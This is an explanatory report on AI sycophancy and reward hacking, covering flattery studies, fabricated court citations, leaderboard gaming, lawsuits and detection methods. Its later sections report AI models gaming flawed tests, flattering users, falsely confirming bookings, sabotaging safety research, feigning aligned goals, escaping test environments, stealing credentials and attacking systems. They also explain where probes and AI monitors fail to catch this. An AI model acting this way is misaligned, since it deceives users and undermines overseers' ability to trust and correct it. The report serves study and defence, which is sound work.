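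The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so a one-point gap could mean that approval raised people's certainty by one point, that criticism lowered it by one point, or some of each. The real conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers measured intentions just after the conversation, but not whether anyone later reconciled.

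Cheng and colleagues used instructions, not training, to produce the flattery. They write that optimising for users' satisfaction has "likely" already made models more sycophantic, but their experiments do not test this. Their results link the harm to sycophantic behaviour, and the evidence on what causes that behaviour is mixed, as the earlier comparison of training stages showed.

Flattery may also affect how people see themselves. PsyPost describes three experiments in which people discussed political issues such as gun control with a chatbot. Sycophantic versions of the chatbot inflated participants' belief that they were better than average.

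### Do chatbots agree 49% more often than people, or 49 percentage points?

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and reported that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* said a model was 49 percent more likely than a person to affirm the user's view, whereas The Decoder described the results as percentage points above a human rate of 39%.

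The Decoder was right that the models endorsed users' actions more often than people did. On general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action in 39.1% of clear verdicts, while the 11 models averaged about 87%, which is 48 percentage points higher and more than twice the human rate. On the Reddit posts, the gap was 51 points. Stanford University (2026) explains that the 49% figure covers these two sets of prompts.

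The 51-point gap needs careful interpretation because the researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, which fixed the human rate at zero. In a third set of prompts, which described potentially harmful actions such as deception, the models endorsed the action in 47% of the responses that gave a clear verdict.

Most replies to the general advice questions contained no clear verdict, and the headline figures leave those replies out. The 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gives the full counts, from which we can calculate each share of all replies:

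| Who replied | Clearly endorsed the action | Clearly did not | Endorsements among clear verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 11% | 3% | 77% |

The most consistent difference between the 11 models and people was that the models rarely objected. People objected in about one reply in five, while no model did so in more than about one in 14. Even Mistral 7B, which endorsed users slightly less often than people did, hardly ever objected. However, the human replies came from advice columnists and popular Reddit comments, and a friend might be gentler. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

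### People prefer the chatbot that makes them think less

Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 people choose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, reports that people liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth.

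The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one, so users may get the less demanding kind of conversation without asking for it. If they rated the chatbot as soon as they finished, they would also rate the validating conversation above the one that engaged them more.

Longer replies don't always reflect better thinking, because people who meet resistance may write more just to defend themselves. People may also feel they have learned something when they haven't. Hall and Hart suggest that people's wish for validation shapes AI, which fits the idea that feedback training rewards flattery. But they compared finished chatbots and did not vary the training, so their results do not show what made the default chatbot behave as it did.

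### Delusions and self-harm

The most serious reports link chatbots to delusions, self-harm and suicide. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) describes people, including an app developer, who came to believe during prolonged chatbot use that they were living inside an AI simulation. Such cases are often called "AI psychosis". Cheng and colleagues mention similar incidents and cite a news report about a lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide. A lawsuit's claims about the cause of a death are allegations until a court has examined them.

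A case report can record what a person experienced and what the chatbot wrote, but it can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who is already becoming unwell may talk to a chatbot more, and the chatbot may then make the illness worse.

Case reports are also not enough to establish how common this harm is. Suppose that one person in 10,000 develops a first psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Among a chatbot's 500 million users, that would be 50,000 people a year, many of whom would have talked to it beforehand. A few dozen published cases would not be surprising even if the chatbot did no harm. But if it caused 5,000 additional cases, those would be hard to spot among the 50,000. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar people with different exposure to chatbots over time, and no reliable estimate of this kind appears to exist.

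Experiments can't directly measure severe harm, because it would be unethical to encourage delusions in volunteers. Cheng and colleagues chose low-stakes conflicts to limit distress, so their results don't cover it. Simulations can test what a chatbot says. Lee describes a Georgia Tech simulation in which an instruction not to simply agree reduced replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%. This shows that the behaviour can be changed, but not how many people it harms.

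No one appears to have shown that feedback training changed a model's replies and that those replies then led to a person's injury. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, training on users' ratings taught a model to encourage relapse and violence, but the users were language models. The case reports involve real people, but they do not identify the training that produced the replies.

Claims about addiction also go further than the evidence. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The review concluded that these bonds can be personally meaningful, but the studies do not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Cheng and colleagues write that sycophancy "promotes dependence", but their evidence is that people trusted the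 chatbot more and said they would return, not that anyone became unable to stop using it.

### When warmth helps

Chatbots can make people in distress feel understood, which is valuable to them. *Do people want empathy from AI?* describes a series of studies in which people could choose to receive an empathetic reply from a human or from an AI. Some described situations they were really facing, and some of the human replies came from experts such as crisis responders. People more often chose a human, but those who chose the AI rated its replies as more empathetic and felt more heard. People who choose an AI may already be well disposed towards it, so the comparison is not quite fair. Still, the benefit is hard to dismiss as imaginary, because feeling heard is itself the benefit.

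Some users told TechRadar that they enjoy their chatbot's encouragement, but others find the same tone so irritating that they change the chatbot's settings or give up on AI.

The benefit may not last. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reproduces the summary of an experiment by Li, Folk and colleagues with 296 students in their first term at university. For two weeks, the students talked to a supportive chatbot, talked to another student or wrote a short journal entry. According to the summary, brief conversations with chatbots have been found to help immediately, but over the two weeks, talking to another student was better for loneliness than talking to the chatbot. According to 404 Media's article of the same title, texting a randomly chosen fellow student every day reduced loneliness by about 9%. A chatbot could still help someone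 who has nobody to text.

A chatbot can be warm without taking the user's side. In the first experiment with imagined scenarios, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the replies approved of people's actions and whether they sounded like a close friend or a machine. Approval affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but tone had no clear effect on either. A chatbot could therefore tell someone that a family argument sounds painful, then ask how their sister-in-law might have felt. The approving chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies.

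### Invented sources in court

Courts provide the best public record of harm from fabrication, because opposing lawyers and judges often look up the cases a filing cites. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by an AI. Most entries concern false citations, and some concern made-up quotations or real cases that a filing misdescribed.

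The database has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at about 712 decisions in December 2025. It held 1,398 in May 2026 and, according to an analysis by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, 2,184 on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States. These are raw counts, which could rise because more people use AI, judges have become better at noticing fabrications, or models fabricate more. The database can't be used to separate these causes.

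People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. People without a lawyer are probably the most at risk, because they may not know how to look up a case and have nobody to do it for them.

Penalties vary widely. Only 158 of the 587 entries involving US lawyers record a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000. The largest is $110,204. Some of these sums include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. Vaquill found 116 entries that record a professional sanction. The following examples are all from 2026:

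| Place | What happened | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | ChatGPT invented police testimony that a lawyer used in a murder appeal | A fine for the lawyer |
| New York | A lawyer submitted false AI citations | The court ended the case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to those who had exposed the problem |
| Delaware | A brief cited authorities that AI had invented | $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers |
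| Ontario | A lawyer used fabricated citations before a professional tribunal | 31,150 Canadian dollars in costs |

The Jerusalem Post reported the New Mexico case in *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Law360 reported the New York case in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* and the Delaware case in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. An expert quoted in Law Times's *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) said the Ontario sum was the highest from any Canadian court or tribunal.

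The user is often not the only person harmed. A lawyer's client can lose time or an argument because of invented citations the client never saw. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order in a criminal case after finding invented citations, and Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI. The defendant had no part in creating those citations but still had to wait for a new decision.

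Medical research carries a similar risk. In the tests by Linardon and colleagues mentioned earlier, GPT-4o fabricated about 28% of its references on body dysmorphic disorder. At that rate, a reading list of 20 references would contain five or six that don't exist. A clinician could waste hours looking for them, or trust the summaries and form a view of a treatment from studies that nobody ran. The tests did not track how readers used the references, so they are not evidence of harm to patients.

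None of these cases identifies feedback training as the cause. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 entries involving US lawyers do not name the AI tool, let alone describe how it was trained. When courts or lawyers named the tool, it was most often ChatGPT, but some lawyers had used products designed for legal research. In Naboulsi's citation experiment, much of the increase in fabrication came before any training on a reward.

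### Why users accept wrong answers

A fluent answer gives people little reason to check it, even though a false citation is easy to check. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Liao and Sundar of how people judge information from chatbots. The more conversational the chatbot, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Sundar suggests that a conversational answer seems tailored to the user's question. Conversation also weakened people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition, which would otherwise make people more cautious.

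This qualifies the finding that a friendly tone did no damage in disputes between people. Those participants could form their own view of the dispute, but someone asking about a medicine or a tax rule may know nothing about the subject and have to judge the answer by its manner alone.

People also find it hard to recognise when a chatbot is flattering them. When Cheng and colleagues asked people to write down their impressions after the live chat, about 7% of those who had talked to the approving chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, much the same as the 8% who had talked to the critical one. In the second experiment that used imagined scenarios, approval had a stronger effect on people who considered its source objective. A person who asks a chatbot for an outside opinion, and believes it is giving one, could end up more mistaken than someone who never asked.

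How often people accept wrong answers depends heavily on the task. In the experiments on hedging and programming described earlier, the rate ranged from about 30% to 59%. Experienced programmers working on their own code might accept fewer wrong answers than the students in the programming experiment, or they might check less because they have more work.

That experiment, by Wen and colleagues, comes closest to showing that training causes this kind of harm, but its reward did not come from people's ratings and nobody used the faulty programs afterward. Liao and Sundar varied how conversational the chatbot was but not its training, so they could attribute misplaced trust only to that style.

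Their study also tested a remedy that gave users ways to verify what the chatbot had said, which made them more sceptical. Such tools work best for claims that a source can confirm or refute. They help less when someone asks whether they were right to shout at their brother, or when a programmer's agent falsely reports that it has reviewed every file.

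## What are the consequences for developers?

Developers need to know whether each new version of a model is better than the last. If they train a model on people's approval and then judge it by the same measure, they can't tell whether it gives better answers or has only become better at pleasing people.

### When approval is both the target and the test

Suppose users approve every correct answer and some of the wrong ones. The satisfaction score is then:

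approval = share correct + (share wrong × false positive rate)

Here are three possible updates to the same model:

| Version | Correct answers | False positive rate | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 60% | 30% | 72% |
| Update A | 71% | 30% | 80% |
| Update B | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Update C | 50% | 60% | 80% |

Updates A, B and C have the same satisfaction score, but A is more accurate, B is only more persuasive, and C is more persuasive but less accurate. The results of the experiments by Wen and colleagues resembled update B, because approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed.

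A/B tests don't solve this. Randomly assigning users to the old or new version lets a company attribute a difference in approval to the update, but it doesn't make approval a better measure of correctness. Adding more users only makes the estimate of approval more precise. OpenAI's test of its flattering GPT-4o update had this weakness. A company that tests ten candidate versions and releases the one users like most is also doing a form of best-of-N selection, even if no rating enters training.

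### Llama 4's two places on the leaderboard

Public leaderboards compare models from different companies in a similar way. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, visitors submit a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that such rankings reward answers for seeming helpful and put little pressure on models to be correct, honest or safe.

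In April 2025 an "experimental chat version" of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena. The standard model later came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

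LMArena's style control can adjust its rankings for length and formatting. With it, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth, so length and formatting probably explain just part of its lead over the standard model. The rest could come from better answers, a more appealing tone or both. Ranks also exaggerate small differences, and The Decoder notes that the scores are often very close.

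Meta had tried many versions before the launch. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta models on the site in a single month. Their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few large companies could test several versions and publish only the best score. That would raise the published score even if all the versions were equally good. If each measured score had a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. On the scale that *RSI Arena* (2026) describes, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, so a 20-point lead means winning about 53%. That small advantage can move a model up several places where scores are close.

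Training on data from the site also helps. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They think the model adapted to the leaderboard rather than improving generally. Some of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena has disputed parts of their criticism.

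Style control has been the default view since May 2025. It estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect from the ratings. But a flattering answer of the same length and format as an honest one keeps whatever advantage the flattery gives it.

People can also cheat on a model's behalf. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated this with more than 100,000 real votes on 55 models. Strategic votes making up less than 2% of the total could lift many models by two or three places. Some of these votes were on pairs that didn't include the favoured model, because a vote against a close rival lowers that rival's score. Combining such votes with carefully chosen prompts and extra copies of other models moved one model up by as much as 45 places. The model doesn't need to have learned anything for this to work. The resulting rankings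 influence which models people use, which companies get funding and how much those companies earn.

### A better model can get worse ratings

Fixing a model that pleases people too much can make it look worse. If a developer reversed update B in the table above, approval would fall from 80% to 72%, although the model would be just as accurate and its mistakes would be easier to spot. A manager who sees only the approval score would have good reason to reject the change. A competitor that kept its more flattering model might also gain users, since many people prefer such models.

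OpenAI faced strong objections when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over protests, and said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

It is hard to know how much of users' attachment to GPT-4o was about flattery. Some had built their work around it or disliked losing a familiar product without warning. Others may have valued its warmth, and a model can be warm without agreeing with everything. The 0.1% figure probably understates GPT-4o's popularity, because most users could no longer choose it. Even so, a small group of very attached customers can make a change difficult.

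Developers don't always have an incentive to make assistants flatter users. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked an already sycophantic assistant less when it was made more sycophantic. Companies that sell coding tools also lose customers if the code doesn't work. The pressure to please is probably strongest where users can't quickly tell that an answer was bad, as with personal advice.

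### Companies that use or adjust someone else's model

Many businesses build products on a model that another company trains and hosts. If the provider bases its reward on feedback from people who chat for fun, its next update may suit them but not, say, a tax adviser's customers. The adviser's staff may notice only that the assistant has become more agreeable, and they can't inspect the reward or retrain the model. Some providers let customers stay on an earlier version, but only until the provider retires it.

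A leaderboard may not help such a business choose. Singh and colleagues point out that the ranked model may not be the one customers can get. A company that picked Llama 4 Maverick because it ranked second would have received the standard version, which ranked 32nd.

Small teams that fine-tune a model on their own customers' ratings control the reward but have little data. In the poisoning experiments by Hillel and colleagues, 200 of 2,000 training examples were enough to teach a model false claims. It would be hard to slip that share into a large company's data, but in a product with 2,000 ratings, one enthusiastic customer could supply 200. That customer could pull the model towards their own tastes without intending any harm.

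Small teams may also struggle to notice the damage. A team would have to check about 1,100 answers from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%. A large company can pay for that before every release, but a team of five may only be able to afford to track the satisfaction score.

### Lawsuits, letters and laws

As of early December 2026, the main legal risk from sycophancy comes from lawsuits against OpenAI in which families, users and state governments allege that ChatGPT's design harmed people. No court appears to have found that sycophancy caused an injury.

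Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) describes *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide, as the case that puts chatbot sycophancy before a jury. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Many other private suits are proceeding together in San Francisco. One of the newest is over the suicide of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), his father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death and made dark statements designed to deepen engagement.

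Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged.

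| Case | Main allegation | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Sycophancy contributed to a teenager's death | Heading for a jury in July 2026 |
| 33 coordinated private suits, including the Habib case | Defective design, negligence and wrongful death | Pending before Judge Ethan Schulman on 1 December 2026 |
| Florida's suit, filed in June 2026 | Concerns similar to those of the eight states | Pending in October 2026 |
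| Eight separate state suits | False claims of safety | Filed on 14 October 2026, no ruling reported |

A central dispute in the San Francisco cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff can win by proving that a defect caused the harm, without proving that the company was careless. The families argue that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was such a defect. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside these rules. The families could still pursue their negligence claims if the court agreed.

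These plaintiffs may not have to prove that human feedback made the model flattering, because a defective design claim is about how the product behaved, whichever stage of training was responsible. Training records could matter more for negligence, because they may show what the company knew. This gives developers a reason to be careful about what they publish. The states' complaints already quote OpenAI's admissions about agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face, so a candid report on a faulty reward could also be used in court.

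In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and other companies, warning them about sycophantic and delusional chatbot replies and asking for safeguards, including independent audits. The letter was not a finding that anyone had broken the law.

Laws on companion chatbots deal with some of the same harms. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and both have rules on telling people that they are talking to a machine. California's law also lets injured users sue, but it exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service. Neither law regulates which rewards developers may use in training.

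Whether software counts as a product or a service is clearer in the European Union, where the revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats it as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

### Does gaming one reward lead to worse conduct elsewhere?

So far, the problems have come from the behaviour that training rewarded. A developer would have a bigger problem if a model that learned to game one reward also began to misbehave in other ways.

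Denison and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2024. Wang and colleagues recount that Denison's team trained assistants on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to exploit in serious ways. Models that had learned the simpler exploits were more likely to use the later ones. In some cases, the models tampered with their own reward without any training on that task.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a broader effect called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks with flaws that let a model pass without solving the problem. Models that learned to exploit the flaws also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' goals.

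In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and gave the model hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. They then put the model in situations where it could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misconduct rose in the training runs where the model learned to cheat, but not in the others.

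Stating in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable prevented most of this. The model still cheated, but its misconduct elsewhere stayed close to that of models that had never cheated. This suggests that cheating leads to other misconduct partly because the model has learned to associate the two. Jose and Stastny also tried to weaken that association beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful. The model then described reward hacking more favourably, but after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's stated views to predict the effects of later training.

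Results differ between models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, reports only partial evidence of the effect and did not find that the permissive prompt helped. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it was hard to get Qwen 3 models to carry cheating over even from one coding problem to another, while OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models did so more readily.

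*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these experiments, in which Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of its own training environments, all known to be exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked another company's systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

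The model behaved well when there was no obvious grader or no reward for misconduct, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself. In the 2025 result, by contrast, the misconduct included sabotage. This model seems to pursue a high score by any available means rather than to behave badly in general. Developers may find that harder to catch than general bad behaviour, because the model has no reason to misbehave in an ordinary safety test that offers no reward. In Anthropic's standard audits, the model was rated no less aligned than the version it started from.

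Qi and colleagues tentatively suggest that reward hacking contributed to recent incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems. Their experiment shows that reward hacking can produce such attacks in a simulation, but they deliberately chose flawed environments, and the agents in those incidents were trained differently.

Some models also reason about grading without anyone trying to encourage it. OpenAI reports that versions of several leading models saved during training discussed, without special prompting, what their graders wanted. It notes that a model might seek a grader's approval for its own sake or to protect another goal, such as avoiding modification.

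### Would human feedback have the same effect?

The rewards in these experiments came mostly from automatic tests, so the results don't carry over directly to models trained on human approval. Naboulsi makes the same point about applying the work of Qi and colleagues to ordinary assistant training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that models' reasoning about exploits tended to increase alongside wider misconduct, but warns that its results on coding tests may not hold for other kinds of grader.

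Flattery may have a weaker effect if misconduct spreads because a model associates an exploit with wrongdoing, as the experiments with permissive prompts suggest. Ending a program before its tests can run is plainly cheating, and a model's training data will include people calling it that, but agreeing with a user looks much more like ordinary politeness. Hiding a failed booking or claiming to have read unopened files is closer to cheating, and might have a stronger effect than flattery.

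Two results hint at a connection. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to game coding tasks also made it more sycophantic, even though sycophancy was not directly rewarded. The concern here is whether the effect also runs the other way. The simulations by Williams and colleagues are closer to that case. A model trained on users' ratings of its advice also began telling users that failed bookings had gone through. But the advice and the false confirmations both please users at their own expense, which is very different from attacking a computer system.

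To justify extending the coding results to human feedback, researchers would need to train copies of one model on real people's ratings, using graders who miss errors for some copies and graders who catch them for others. They would then give every copy coding and security tasks with no user to please, some with an obvious score to win and some without. If only the copies trained with graders who missed errors began to cheat or attack other systems, human approval could cause the wider misconduct too. The experiment would need several training runs and more than one model family, because results in the coding experiments have varied with both.

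## How can developers detect and prevent it?

Developers need to measure reward hacking to tell whether a remedy works. The most direct way is to compare graders' approval with correctness, before and after training, on questions whose answers the developers already know.

### Comparing approval with correctness

Suppose graders judge 200 answers from the old version of a model and 200 from the new one, on the same questions. These counts are invented:

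| Answers that were | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right and approved | 108 | 112 |
| Right and rejected | 12 | 10 |
| Wrong and approved | 24 | 39 |
| Wrong and rejected | 56 | 39 |

Approval rose from 66% to 75.5%, but correctness rose only from 60% to 61%, and 15 of the 19 extra approvals went to wrong answers. The false positive rate rose from 30% (24 of 80) to 50% (39 of 78). That increase is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

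The graders should not know which version wrote an answer, and no grader should judge the same question twice. They should have the same time and tools as the graders whose approval is used to compute the reward, because the test is meant to show what those graders miss. Human evaluation takes a lot of time, and Wen and colleagues needed 150 hours of it for their study of two tasks.

The test also requires known correct answers. These exist for programming tasks and factual questions, but not for personal advice, such as whether a user should apologise to their brother. There, a developer can use the judgments of an independent panel instead, although the panel may have its own biases.

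### Two checks that missed the damage

Checking for signs of deception inside the model would take fewer resources. Developers could do this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had achieved an AUROC of 99.3% on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 50%.

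A probing method that detects sleeper agents did no better than chance on models whose wrong answers had become more convincing through reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that a sleeper agent's activations change in a distinctive way when the trigger appears, while a model rewarded for persuasive answers may process its right and wrong answers alike. A probe's success at detecting deliberately planted deception is therefore not good evidence that it will catch unintended errors. Probes can still work on specific faults. Naboulsi's classifier detected fabricated citations well, but he had trained it on examples of them.

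Standard benchmarks can also fail to detect harmful models. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed them. Benchmark prompts rarely include a failed booking to conceal or a user whose profile shows they would welcome bad advice, so such a model has little opportunity to misbehave.

Averages can hide the problem even if the test uses realistic conversations. If 2% of users are gameable and the model starts giving all of them harmful replies, the overall rate of harmful replies rises by only two percentage points. A better test sends the same message with different user profiles and compares the replies. This comparison immediately showed the difference for the restaurant owner Mateo.

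### Can an AI monitor recognise reward hacking?

Developers can also have a language model read transcripts and flag suspicious ones. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 public datasets into a common benchmark for such monitors. The study tested six inexpensive models, without special training, on 5,021 responses, some clean and some containing reward hacking. Each model estimated the probability that a response was a hack.

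The table leaves out Grok 4.1 Fast, which became unavailable before the tests were complete. The tool-use datasets contain long records of agents working on software and research tasks.

| Monitor | AUROC | Clean responses wrongly flagged | Accuracy on tool-use datasets | Accuracy on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.2% | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96.0% | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
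| Llama 4 Maverick | 93.6% | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.0% | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 81.7% | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The four best monitors in the table were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the tool-use datasets, which most resemble the work of a coding agent. These datasets differ from the others in several ways, so the length of the transcripts may not be the only cause.

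The scores also don't cover flattery, because the benchmark tests for sycophancy only in a separate set of multiple-choice questions. Skill at one format may not carry over to another. When Quan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the multiple-choice questions, it reached an AUROC of 99.9% on new ones but 49.2% on written responses, which is no better than guessing.

False alarms matter more in a product than in a benchmark, where about half the responses are hacks. Suppose only one response in 1,000 is a hack, and a monitor catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 2.2% of clean responses. Out of 100,000 responses, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 2,200. Only about one flag in 25 would be right, so someone would have to review the flags or use a second, more expensive monitor to check them.

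### Making the exploit readable

People can't read what a model learns through reinforcement learning, because it is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, changed the model's written instructions instead of its weights. Their method starts with a simple system prompt and tries it on a few tasks. A second model receives the answers and their rewards, then proposes new instructions. If the reward rises, the method adds the new prompt to a pool of candidates for further improvement.

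They tested this on three rewards with known flaws:

- In a multiple-choice test, half of the questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward went to answers that followed the hint.
- In conversations about delusional ideas, such as streetlights built to spy on the user, the reward favoured agreement only if the user trusted AI uncritically.
- In a word puzzle, the model had to list possible faults in its own solution, but an AI grader read the list and could lower the score because of it.

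Optimised prompts that led to frequent reward hacking usually described the strategy in plain language. Models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned their strategies less consistently in their written reasoning. In the delusion task, they rarely explained in their reasoning why they corrected some users and agreed with others.

An exploit that people can read is also easier to remove. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the parts of each prompt that described reward hacking. The training reward fell, but hacking became less common and the true reward rose. This could help when the reward comes from people's preferences, because a developer can delete an instruction to flatter trusting users without changing what those users like.

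The method uses much less compute than reinforcement learning, which needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many runs of the model. But in two of the three tasks, no prompt matched the reward that reinforcement learning achieved, so developers would probably use the method to examine a reward before training on it rather than to replace training. Reading the prompts can also miss reward hacking, because in rare cases a prompt led to it indirectly, without describing it. The model that removed the exploits had information about what to look for, and all the tests used one mid-sized model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to follow the prompts.

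### Where the data comes from, and who grades it

Some sycophancy arises before anyone rates an answer, so better ratings can't remove all of it. Yang and colleagues, who compared training stages in three open models, recommend starting with the data used for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. They found an activation pattern associated with sycophancy in the models and used it to score the training data from every stage. A developer could use such scores to find candidates for removal, but would have to retrain the model to learn whether removing them helps. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest auditing human preference data in a similar way and giving less weight to comparisons that reward undeserved agreement.

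Independent graders, who rate answers to other people's prompts, should also reduce sycophancy if an untested conjecture by Shapira and colleagues is right. The benefit should shrink as the user's mistake becomes more common. Suppose that people who share a false belief prefer an agreeing answer 80% of the time, while everyone else prefers it 30%. If 20% of independent graders share the belief, the agreeing answer wins 40% of comparisons. If 60% share it, the agreeing answer wins 60%, and training still favours it.

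Independent graders would therefore help more with unusual mistakes than with popular misconceptions. They also have to guess what the user wanted, so a developer could let users judge whether an answer addressed their question and have independent graders judge whether it was true.

### More time, better tools and AI critics

Graders who have more time should catch more errors, but the cost rises quickly. OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts with at least four answers each. Checking every answer for ten minutes, the limit Wen and colleagues set for programs, would take 22,000 hours. They paid graders up to $9 for each program checked, and at that rate the checks would cost nearly $1.2 million. No experiment described here measured how much this would lower the false positive rate. A cheaper approach is to check a random sample thoroughly and use the results to estimate how many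 errors the quicker graders miss.

An AI critic could show graders which parts of an answer to check. Quan and colleagues tested a similar division of work between two AI models, in which one quoted the most suspicious passages from a transcript and the other judged only those passages. When Qwen 3.5 Flash did both jobs, its AUROC was 95.8%, close to the 97.7% it achieved by reading whole transcripts. When the weaker GPT-5 Nano chose the passages, the AUROC fell to 87.9%. A person who reads only what a weak critic quotes may also miss important evidence, so graders should be able to see the full answer. The experiment did not include human graders, so we can't tell from it how much a critic would help or mislead them.

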